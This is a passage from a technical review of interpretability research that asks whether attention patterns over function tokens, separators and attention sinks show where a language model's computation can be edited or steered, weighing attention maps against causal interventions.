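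One possible explanation is that the reported figures are averages over all tokens five places back, including content tokens. The starting values, 0.0113 for OPT-1.3B and 0.0112 for LLaMA-1B, match or nearly match the averages for all tokens at that distance, 0.0113 and 0.0110. If the figures are such averages, losses at content tokens would have hidden much of the gain at function tokens. The true change would then be larger than 16% to 24%, making the lack of any improvement more surprising. But if the figures describe function tokens alone, the bias was much less effective than it should have been, and a null result is less surprising.

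Dangal and Shakya checked the change in attention only at distance 5, although the hypothesis is mainly about distances of 40 or more. They list this as a limitation. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and none has had the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

Even a clean null result from increasing attention to function tokens would not show that this attention is unimportant. Training adjusts a model's attention so that it predicts well, so the existing amount may already be about right. Removing the attention would be a better test of whether it matters.

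Dangal and Shakya also conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their representations, not through the attention they receive. They base this partly on other experiments, in which replacing prepositions or inserting commas affected predictions in some models. But the information at a comma can affect predictions beyond the very next token only if some later token attends to it, so the two routes are not really alternatives.

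Their result is also compatible with the success of attention-guided steering, because they never added a vector at a function token. Their experiment is, however, evidence against the simpler inference that a token receiving little attention would be more useful if it received more.

### Whether the decline predicts retrieval

Their other main experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at finding information. Each prompt contained four facts with invented names, all in the same sentence pattern and separated by filler text, followed by a cue for one of the names. A trial counted as a success if the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. The table compares the success rates, from 200 trials each, with the share of attention left at the same distance (average attention divided by its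 value at distance 5).

| Distance | GPT-2: attention left | GPT-2: success | LLaMA-1B: attention left | LLaMA-1B: success | OPT-1.3B: attention left | OPT-1.3B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 14.5% | 55% | 35.5% | 62% | 36.0% |
| 50 | 10% | 15.5% | 15% | 44.0% | 21% | 67.0% |
| 80 | 8% | 10.0% | 10% | 58.5% | 18% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the rate of decline does not predict retrieval. They say their strongest evidence is that OPT-1.3B pulls ahead of LLaMA-1B as distance grows, which they describe as the opposite of what the decline would predict.

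This seems to be a mistake. LLaMA-1B's attention falls faster and it retrieves less well, as one would expect if the decline mattered. At distance 80, the three models rank in the same order on attention and retrieval success. Between distances 10 and 80, the ratio of OPT-1.3B's average attention to LLaMA-1B's grows from 1.15 to 1.83, and OPT-1.3B's lead in success rate grows from half a point to 25.5 points. The comparison can't establish a link between attention and retrieval, because the three models differ in size, training and design, but it isn't evidence against one.

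Other results in the same data support Dangal and Shakya's conclusion better. Between distances 10 and 80, average attention in LLaMA-1B fell by more than 80%, while its success rate rose from 35.5% to 58.5%. OPT-1.3B's success rate more than doubled. If average attention limited retrieval, both models should have got worse. However, moving the target further away also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart, so Dangal and Shakya preferred to compare models at the same distance. That comparison gives them one piece of evidence if it uses attention itself instead of its rate of decline. At distance 80, GPT-2's average attention is higher than LLaMA-1B's (0.0015 against 0.0011), yet its success rate is below chance, as it is at every other distance. But GPT-2 is also a tenth of LLaMA-1B's size, which could explain its poor performance.

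### What an average over heads leaves out

Average attention at a given distance might also fail to predict retrieval for a simpler reason. A head that always puts all its attention on the relevant name can still have a low average at each distance, because the name's position varies. If the name is equally likely to be at any of 400 distances, the head's average attention at each one is 1/400, or 0.0025, which is close to the tiny averages that Dangal and Shakya measured at 80 tokens.

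Heads somewhat like this exist. In Mistral-7B, Oskin looked for heads that help predict the next word by attending to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Of the 16 best on one half of the test texts, 13 were also among the best on the other half, all of them in layers 15 to 22. Many more heads attend to distant content words, but Oskin could predict the next word better by copying what followed the word these few attended to than by using any of the rules Oskin built without attention.

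Adding the same bias to every head cannot show what would happen if one changed only a few heads like these. The bias may also help in some heads and do harm in others, so that the effects cancel. Ortu and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that promote a word they attend to and others that suppress it, so the effects of extra attention in both groups would partly cancel. Pulling attention away from sinks can also do harm. Oskin found that spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens hurt predictions more than switching the head off, in both of the layers tested. A sink lets a head add almost nothing to the representation, but a bias towards commas and prepositions makes such a head copy something from them.

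Averaging may also explain part of a negative result in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only message that had an effect received less attention. This is direct evidence against ranking messages by how much attention they receive, but it rests on 36 matched cases and on attention in one layer, averaged over that layer's heads.

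Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, made a more selective change and got a much larger effect. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options instead of generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya computes the option's score from a marker token placed before them. When the names were moved onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name in 66.9% of cases. Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in 4 of the 28 layers reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their proper places stayed at about 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect.

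The attention map would have predicted fairly well which layers mattered, but not which heads. Blocking tended to matter more in layers where the markers attended more to the names (a rank correlation of 0.73). Across individual heads, the correlation was 0.01, perhaps partly because no head mattered much alone. The largest effect of removing a single head was 8.8 percentage points.

Khan and colleagues also examined two versions of Laya that had been trained on options with shuffled names. These versions followed a misplaced name in only 11% and 14% of cases, but they were still reading the names, which the descriptions normally outweighed. When the researchers blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions, both versions went back to following the names, in 56% to 58% of cases.

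## The view that attention suggests a site and intervention must confirm it

In Laya, the attention map would have helped Khan and colleagues choose which layers to block, but not which heads. Mixed results like this are compatible with the third position in the dispute, which holds that attention only suggests sites and interventions must test them. One run of a model gives the attention weights of every head, while testing the heads one at a time takes at least one more run per head.

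Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation between two things does not establish that changing one would change the other. An attention map is evidence only of correlation. They are also cautious about successful interventions. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse a request, this shows that the change causes refusals under the conditions tested, but the layer may still not be *the* refusal mechanism.

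*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows this approach. It studies why models abandon a correct answer when the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B". Some heads attend from the last token mostly to the letter B, but they might do so simply because the model is about to answer B. The paper therefore uses attention only to describe the heads and bases its causal claims on interventions.

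### When a function/content split would be evidence of a mechanism

Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention mass on commas, prepositions and articles, and a researcher proposes that these function tokens hold a summary of the clause for later tokens to read. The split would be evidence for this mechanism if changing the head's attention to function tokens changed the output as the proposal predicts, and the same change to comparable content tokens did not. It would be a guide to editing only if edits at the function tokens also worked better than edits elsewhere. The relevant tests, from weakest to strongest, are:

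1. The pattern recurs across prompts. This rules out an accident of one text.
2. The pattern differs from a control condition. If 60% of the tokens in the text are function tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would produce the same figure. A control rules out patterns that would appear whatever the model was doing.
3. Removing the pattern changes the output. This rules out attention that has no effect, for example because the value vectors are close to zero.
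4. Transplanting the pattern alone from another run moves the output towards that run's. This makes it unlikely that removal merely did general damage, and shows that where the head reads matters even when the value vectors stay the same.
5. An edit at the proposed site beats equally well-optimised edits at matched sites. This rules out an edit that would have worked almost anywhere.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that ablations and transplants have some effect unrelated to the variable under test, so a control should match the real intervention in everything except that variable. For the 60% head, this would mean comparing function tokens with content tokens that have similar positions and receive similar attention mass from the same head.

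Gupta and colleagues' transplant shows how a control can go wrong. They compared two versions of a model, from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which made the cue more influential. In six middle layers, they ran each version with the attention weights that the other computed for the same prompt. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. (Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they transplanted attention weights in looped transformers.)

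The researchers had decided in advance that the chosen layers must move the effect more than twice as far as any control set. Tulu failed this test because some random sets of six layers moved the effect 63% to 74% of the way. These sets all included layer 17, which contains the head that does most to pass the cue on to the answer. In a second round that excluded layer 17, none of the 20 random sets for either model reached 30%. The middle layers therefore seem to matter, but the effect can also travel through layer 17.

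The comparison of optimised edits comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), which starts with an existing method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. The method picks the heads whose outputs best allow a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones, and doesn't use attention patterns. With the method's usual vectors, the chosen heads clearly beat 16 random sets of heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

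Wang and Veitch then optimized the edits at each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as training all the heads' output matrices together. Wang and Veitch also optimized edits at 24 random single heads, and five of these did as well as training all the matrices.

These edits were not fully local. Wang and Veitch restricted the heads through which an edit could write, but let its strength depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit to one head could use information from the other 31. Even so, the result is strong evidence that we can learn little about whether a site is special from the success of an edit there. The model may still use the chosen heads to answer truthfully, because a head can be part of the normal mechanism without being the best place to edit.

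### A study of language model introspection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, a September 2026 preprint by Zou, Sun and colleagues, shows how attention and intervention can be used together. Each prompt lists ten words, labelled "TOKEN 0" to "TOKEN 9". The researchers either add a vector for a concept to the representation of one word or add nothing, leaving the text the same in both cases, and ask the model which position they changed.

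Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that the models were good at locating, so these rates would be lower for typical concepts. With random vectors of the same size, the models were right less than 7% of the time.

To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced each head's output at the last token in runs with an added vector with its output from a run without the vector. For most heads, this made almost no difference. The largest drops in accuracy came from one or two heads in a single layer of each model, and the researchers call these router heads.

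The researchers looked at attention only after this. Adding the vector made the router heads attend more to the token after the altered word, rather than to the word itself. In this prompt, that token is usually the "TOKEN" that begins the next label. The researchers show this pattern on only one prompt per head, so the attention maps alone would be weak evidence.

To test whether the router heads' attention determines which position the model names, researchers added the vector at one position and set these heads' attention entirely on the token after a different word. If it does, the model should name the second position. The table shows results averaged over six ways of labelling the positions.

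| Model | Named the position the router heads attended to | Named the position with the vector | Named another position | Answered "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 5.5% | 30.8% |

In Qwen and Llama, this is a large effect for a change to one or two heads. In Gemma, the effect is weaker and depends on the labels. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, Gemma's answer was still the position with the vector more often than the position the heads attended to (46.7% against 35.5%).

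Putting all of a head's attention on one token is artificial, but another experiment used only head outputs that the model had produced itself. It tested a second group of 32 heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, which influence whether the model reports any change. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without the vector, "none" answers rose from 24–38% to 61–82%.

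The researchers then took a run without a vector and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with the vector at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the vector at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

### Where a head reads and where the change was made

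The researchers inserted the vector at one token, but the router heads attended to the next. Attention can show where a model reads information, which may differ from where the information was inserted. The vector was inserted at one of the first four layers and the router heads are in layers 17 to 29, so its effects could spread across many layers before reaching them. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which describes a similar experiment with whole sentences, notes that attention in later layers can carry such a change to later tokens. Moving information by one token is especially easy because many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces this behaviour to several heads in the model it examines.

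After redirection, the router heads attended to a token that followed an unaltered word, yet the model often named that word's position. The token must therefore contain something that identifies its place in the list even without an added vector, and the heads seem to copy this information. The vector probably matters to these heads mainly because it makes them attend to the right place.

A researcher who saw only the attention maps might choose to edit at "TOKEN". That could work, but Zou and colleagues do not report adding a vector there or pointing the router heads at the altered word itself. The function/content split would not help much with this choice either, because "TOKEN" is a noun, and so a content token by part of speech, but works more like a separator in this prompt.

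### Why a head attends to a token

A head could attend to a comma because it is a comma or because of what the comma's representation contains about the clause. The attention weight would be the same. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that could help to tell these cases apart. It uses a separately trained network to break each representation into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

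s = Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ (fₘ · Wfₙ) + bias and error terms

Here aₘ is the activity of feature fₘ at the token that attends, bₙ is the activity of feature fₙ at the token it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features contribute most to the score.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The method suggests that the relevant heads look partly for any name and partly for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from only the attention calculation of the heads that contributed most, about 3% to 10% of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts instead. The researchers left the values unchanged, so this tests why the heads attend to "Sally" separately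 from what they copy.

The method explains attention scores, but the softmax weighs each token's score against the others, so a token can receive most of the attention because all the others have low scores. Kamath and colleagues have to inspect features by hand to find those that lower a score. They also leave out the effect of word order, and their features do not reproduce the representations exactly. In a multiple-choice example, the method showed that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but the reconstruction errors hid how the model had determined which option was correct.

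Other heads can also compensate for an edit. Freezing the attention of the unedited heads more than halved the number of heads that had to be edited to get the same effect.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that attract a head's attention need not be the ones whose content affects the output. This may be the most important gap for editing. Removing the feature that draws a head to a comma could stop the head from reading there without changing the information stored at the comma.

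### The cost of testing and the reliability of patches

Supporters of attention-guided editing can reply that causal tests take too much compute to use everywhere. Patching the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,024 runs per prompt, and testing every pair would take 523,776. Zou and colleagues ran 1.62 million trials per model in their redirection experiment to learn about one or two heads. But Davarmanesh and colleagues could choose tokens before generating any steered answers.

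That saving is useful only if the attention screen keeps the right sites. A search for heads that attend to the altered word could easily have missed the router heads, which attended to the next token instead. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes such a search and acknowledges that the relevant heads might attend to other tokens that carry the signal. Gupta and colleagues found important heads that usually attend most strongly to tokens other than the cued letter. In one experiment, patching three of these heads undid almost as many wrong answers as patching them along with three heads that do attend to the letter.

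Sceptics can object that the interventions are unreliable too. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common methods often create representations unlike any the model normally produces. These representations can activate pathways the model would not otherwise use, yet still produce the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but interventions could activate them, and optimised interventions were especially likely to. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful optimised interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways. These figures exclude a type of pathway designed to be hard to detect.

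The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one task, but only for optimised interventions that Liu and Chen had kept out of the main directions in which representations normally vary. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

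Wang and Veitch's edits at random heads may have succeeded through pathways of this kind. Someone who only wants more truthful answers might not mind, provided the edit also works on new questions. But comparing optimised edits is then a better test of where a model can be edited than of how it normally works.

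## How attention divides between function tokens and content tokens

A language model can seem to attend mostly to function tokens or mostly to content tokens, and changing either how the tokens are sorted or how attention is measured can reverse the result.

### Three ways to sort tokens

The simplest way to separate function tokens from content tokens is with a word list, such as the 19 articles, prepositions and punctuation marks that Dangal and Shakya count as function tokens. They cite *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) as the source of these categories, but that paper sorts tokens by frequency. In a sample of a billion tokens from a training corpus, Zhang, Lin and Li found that the 122 most frequent tokens made up 40% of all occurrences. They count those 122 as function tokens and all others as content tokens.

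A frequency rule needs no grammatical analysis and can classify word fragments such as "ing". But the 122 function tokens include "people", "time", "new", "said" and all ten digits, and they leave out "she" and "under". The cut-off is also arbitrary, and at 39% "people" and the question mark would have been content tokens. Zhang, Lin and Li reasonably present their rule as an approximation to the linguistic distinction, but some of their findings about "function tokens" may instead be about numbers and everyday nouns.

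A part-of-speech tagger uses the surrounding sentence, so it can label "like" as a preposition in "sings like a bird" and as a verb in "I like birds", while a fixed list has to treat both the same way. Researchers still have to decide which tags count as function words. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) includes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, auxiliary verbs and pronouns, and puts punctuation in a separate group with special tokens, such as the marker at the beginning of a text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) includes only determiners and prepositions.

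The table sorts the sentence "She said new people waited under the bridge." by each rule, using Kobyzev and colleagues' choice of tags.

| Token | Word list | Frequency | Part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | content | content | function |
| said | content | function | content |
| new | content | function | content |
| people | content | function | content |
| waited | content | content | content |
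| under | content | content | function |
| the | function | function | function |
| bridge | content | content | content |
| . | function | function | separate group |

The three rules agree on only three of the nine tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, function tokens would receive 22% of it by the word list, 56% by frequency and 33% by tags. The gap is about as large in ordinary text. By Zhang, Lin and Li's counts, the items on Dangal and Shakya's list make up roughly 19% of tokens (leaving out capitalised forms), while the frequency rule covers 40%. If a head is reported to put 40% of its attention on function tokens, that could therefore be about twice what an even spread would give them or no more than that, depending on the rule used.

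### Separators and attention sinks

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. The model was given pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with a separator token after each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. Attention spread evenly over all 128 tokens would have given the two separators about 1.6% in total. In the deepest layers, many heads attended to full stops and commas instead.

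One possible explanation is that a separator gathers information about its paragraph for later layers to use, much as Dangal and Shakya hypothesised for commas and prepositions. Clark and colleagues doubted this because such a separator should attend widely across the paragraph, whereas more than 90% of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other.

They suggested instead that a head attends to a separator when its usual function does not apply. For example, in one head that links the object of a verb to the verb, most words other than nouns attend to the separator. They also used gradients to estimate the effect of slightly changing attention to the separators, and found that from layer 5 onwards BERT's predictions would change very little.

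In text generators, the first token often plays a similar role, receiving a head's attention when no other token is relevant. Vig and Belinkov (2019) found in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* that GPT-2 small gives the first token of a sentence 57% of its attention on average, and that some heads give it more than 97%.

An attention sink like this can distort a function/content split because the first token can belong to either group. More than half of GPT-2's attention may count as attention to function tokens if the first word is "The", but as attention to content tokens if it is "Paris". Excluding the sink raises the other tokens' shares. For example, if a head gives 57% of its attention to the first token and 20% to determiners, determiners get 47% of what is left.

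Averages by distance have the same problem. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, the averages jumped at a distance of 100 tokens, where some of the measurements fell on the first token. Between distances 95 and 100, the average rose about 9-fold in GPT-2 (from 0.0017 to 0.0156), 13-fold in OPT-1.3B and 29-fold in LLaMA-1B. If GPT-2's first token received 57% of the attention here too, the jump would require only about 1 in 40 of the measurements at distance 100 to fall on that token.

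Leaving that distance out, as Dangal and Shakya did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sink also lowers the averages everywhere else by taking attention that other tokens could have received. At a distance of 80, the averages were between 0.0011 and 0.0021, while a token that attended evenly to 80 positions would give each of them 0.0125. Dangal and Shakya suggest that sinks may also account for this shortfall.

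### Parts of speech by layer

Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention went to each part of speech across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, excluding attention to the first token. The five heads that attended most to determiners were all in the first four of the 12 layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three.

Heads differed widely. One head gave 43% of its attention to nouns, while the average over all heads was 21%. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than twice the average share. A single function/content figure for the whole model would hide most of this variation. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to test how function words help with learning grammar. In the models trained on text with natural function words, a few heads, mainly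 in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to those words.

Vig and Belinkov also measured how much of each head's attention comes from different types of token. They excluded attention to the first token, which receives nearly all the attention from some tokens. Without this exclusion, punctuation would supply the same share in every head, because each token's attention adds up to the same total. The ten heads in which punctuation supplied the largest share were all in the last six layers. In those heads, punctuation marks seem to attend more to the rest of the sentence than most words do. This is compatible with the idea that punctuation marks collect information, though it does not show that they keep it.

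### Punctuation as a separate group

In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divided tokens into punctuation, function words and content tokens (which they call conceptual). They gave Llama 2 7B the questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and measured how much the first token of each answer attended to each group.

In the first five of the 32 layers, punctuation received the most attention. Over the next 12 layers, attention shifted towards content tokens. It moved away from them in layers 17 to 27 and returned in the last four. Function words received little attention in any layer.

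Researchers could report from the same data that function tokens dominate the early layers if they count punctuation as function tokens, as Dangal and Shakya do, or that function tokens get little attention in any layer if they keep punctuation separate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues also put the marker at the beginning of the text in the punctuation group. This marker received strong attention in nearly every layer in their example question about the most popular sport in Japan, so an attention sink may account for much of the "punctuation" result.

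Including the beginning marker can change whether function tokens or content tokens receive more attention. For example, an early layer might give 60% of its attention to the beginning marker, 4% to the question mark, 12% to function words and 24% to content tokens. If the marker and the question mark count as function tokens, function tokens receive 76% of the attention and content tokens 24%. If the marker is excluded, content tokens receive 60% of the remaining attention and function tokens 40%.

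The researchers then blocked attention to each group in different layers and measured accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Blocking punctuation tended to do the most harm, and blocking function words did very little. The researchers acknowledge that the beginning marker may explain the harm from blocking punctuation. Oskin found in Mistral-7B that moving attention away from sinks can do harm by itself.

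The small effect of blocking attention to function words is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers blocked attention only from the position that produces the output. Information at "the" or "in" could still have reached that position through other words in the question.

They used these disruptions to reduce false answers. Their method computes next-token probabilities with and without the attention blocked, and favours tokens that become less likely when it is blocked. They report better factual accuracy on several benchmarks. This is an unusual use of an attention map, because the method picks places where an edit makes the model worse and then pushes the output away from the worsened model's predictions. Success would show that the disruption produces informative errors, but not that these are good places to add a steering vector.

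### Counting what a head copies

All the shares so far use attention weights alone. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, also took into account the size of the vector that each weight multiplies. They wrote a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after the output matrix. They measured the token's contribution by the length of aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), which is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector.

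Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a comma whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 on a noun whose vector has length 1.0. The comma contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the noun contributes 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30, so the noun contributes five times as much as the comma even though it gets half the attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using Clark and colleagues' data, and found that separators, full stops and commas had large attention weights but generally small contributions. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). This correlation was much weaker for full stops and commas (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06).

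Common words also contributed less than their attention weights suggested. A word's rarity barely correlated with its attention weight (0.06), but rarer words had longer vectors (0.75). Without the special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.69, so BERT also attended slightly more to rarer words. This gives some support to sorting tokens by frequency, since frequency is related to what heads copy, but not to a cutoff after the 122nd token, because the relationship holds across the whole frequency range.

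Vector lengths usually differ less than in the example of the comma and the noun. In an average head, they typically varied by about 22% either side of their mean, but in the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The researchers used a German-to-English translation model as an independent check. They matched each English word to the German word that contributed most to it, then compared the pairs with a reference set. Matching words by contribution produced more accurate pairs than matching them by attention weight, which is good evidence that the correction captures something about the words' meaning.

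Methods that don't rely on attention support the same conclusion. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares parts of speech by attribution scores, which estimate how much each word affects a model's prediction. In all three models tested, function words clustered near the bottom, with prepositions lowest. Content words had a higher median score but varied widely, and adverbs and numerals scored almost as low as function words.

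### Direction and small vectors

Later work found short sink vectors in newer text generators too. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in five Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) contains a short proof that this allows a head to do almost nothing. The output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the vectors' lengths:

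‖Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖

If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a vector of length 0.1, and the rest to tokens with vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.19.

Length can still mislead, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include direction. For a head with output oᵢ, token j's contribution is

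cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, f(xⱼ))

The contributions add up to 1, and a token whose vector points against the output has a negative contribution. If the comma's vector pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the noun's and nothing else contributed, the output would have length 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. The noun's contribution would be 1.25 and the comma's −0.25.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures in four text generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ones to zero, and checked how much worse the model predicted the text. A good measure should rank tokens by how much they matter. Raw attention did worst, multiplying it by length helped, and including direction did best.

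The test somewhat favours their measure, because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly what the measure counts. But they judged the effect by the model's final predictions, many steps later, so the result was not guaranteed. They also left sinks out of the deletions, so sinks alone don't explain raw attention's poor performance, and dropping the first token from an attention map fixes only part of the problem.

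The same work suggests that sinks are not always inactive. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that sink vectors tend to point against those of other tokens, and they argue that sinks cancel the small amounts of information that build up from many weak attention weights. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output, so only some sinks are close to inactive.

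Models may also benefit from keeping some attention to punctuation and special tokens, especially in early layers. Kobyzev and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged their scores on eight tests. Standard attention scored 47.2%. An earlier design that can give such tokens negative attention scored 47.6%, and their own design, which reduces this attention without making it negative, scored 48.9%. Smaller models scored lower with their design in only the lower half of the layers (39.0%) than with standard attention (39.8%). These gaps are small, and the designs differ in other ways.

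### From a split to an edit

Raw attention weights can show that a head favours function tokens if a study states how it sorts tokens into function and content, excludes attention sinks, and compares the split with uniform attention. The weights don't measure how much the head copies from those tokens.

Correcting for vector length can lead to the wrong choice of where to steer. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure captures what a head copies from a comma in a normal run, but steering adds a new vector to the comma's representation. If the attention weights stay the same, a head with weights of 0.6 on the comma and 0.3 on the noun copies 60% of whatever the new vector adds to the comma's value vector, but only 30% of what it would add to the noun's. The original length of the value vector doesn't affect these percentages. A comma that contributes almost nothing in a normal run could therefore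 be a better place than the noun to add information.

Sinks may be an exception. Cunningham and Muça Cirone note that earlier work found the vectors representing sink tokens to be unusually long. Models rescale each representation before computing attention, so a steering vector of ordinary size might have little effect on a sink. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports consistent gains from injecting information into sink tokens, in models that handle several kinds of input. This arithmetic also covers only one head, and whether the model's answer changes depends too on what later layers do with the information the head copies.

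## Whether function tokens hold information that can be edited

A model predicts the next token from a comma's representation, and later tokens can also copy information from that representation through attention. Editing that representation to change an answer 50 tokens later depends on this copying. There is good evidence that function tokens such as commas contain information about the text before them, but less evidence that later tokens copy that information from them.

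### How many features function tokens activate

Zhang and colleagues propose the function token hypothesis, which is that function tokens activate whichever features of the context best predict the next token. The hypothesis is also that, during training, the model learns most of its features by trying to predict the content tokens that follow function tokens.

To count features, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation x into features much as Kamath and colleagues' network does:

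x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each fᵢ is the direction of one feature, zᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for every zᵢ that isn't zero, so only a few features are active at each token. The autoencoders for Gemma2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had about a million features per layer.

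The researchers ran about 5 million tokens of text through the model and linked a token to a feature if the feature was ever active on that token. The ten most frequent tokens, including the full stop, the comma and "the", were linked to 76.5% of the features at layer 20, and the full stop alone was linked to 51.3%.

One activation is enough for a link, so frequent tokens have a big advantage. In the researchers' larger token count, "the" makes up 3.2% of tokens, which would be about 160,000 occurrences in this sample. Suppose a feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being active at any token, whatever the token is. The probability of a link after n occurrences is

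1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This is about 80% for "the" and 0.5% for a name that occurs 500 times. Frequent tokens could therefore be linked to most features even if the model treated all tokens alike.

A fairer test would compare 500 random occurrences of "the" with 500 occurrences of a name. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a control. "The" might still be linked to more features, because it appears in 91% of documents and so in more varied contexts, but the 76.5% figure doesn't show whether it would be. The same ten tokens had links to only 48.5% of features at layer 9. They occur equally often at every layer, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference, but features at layer 20 may be active more often at tokens of all kinds.

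Their example prompts are better evidence because they don't depend on frequency. In "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", a feature for speaking Chinese first became active at "Chinese" and one for Russia at "Russia". Later function tokens, such as the newline at the end of the prompt, activated these features again. When "UK" replaced "Russia", the same function tokens activated a different combination of features. The researchers saw little evidence of this at content tokens, but they describe only two such prompts.

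Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the earlier text a single token's representation contains. They combined the token's representations from every layer into one vector eᵢ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding words from it. The token's score is

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

so a lower score means a better reconstruction. On Wikipedia text, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns had some of the highest. Frequency may help here too, since the reconstructing model gets far more practice with "the" than with any noun.

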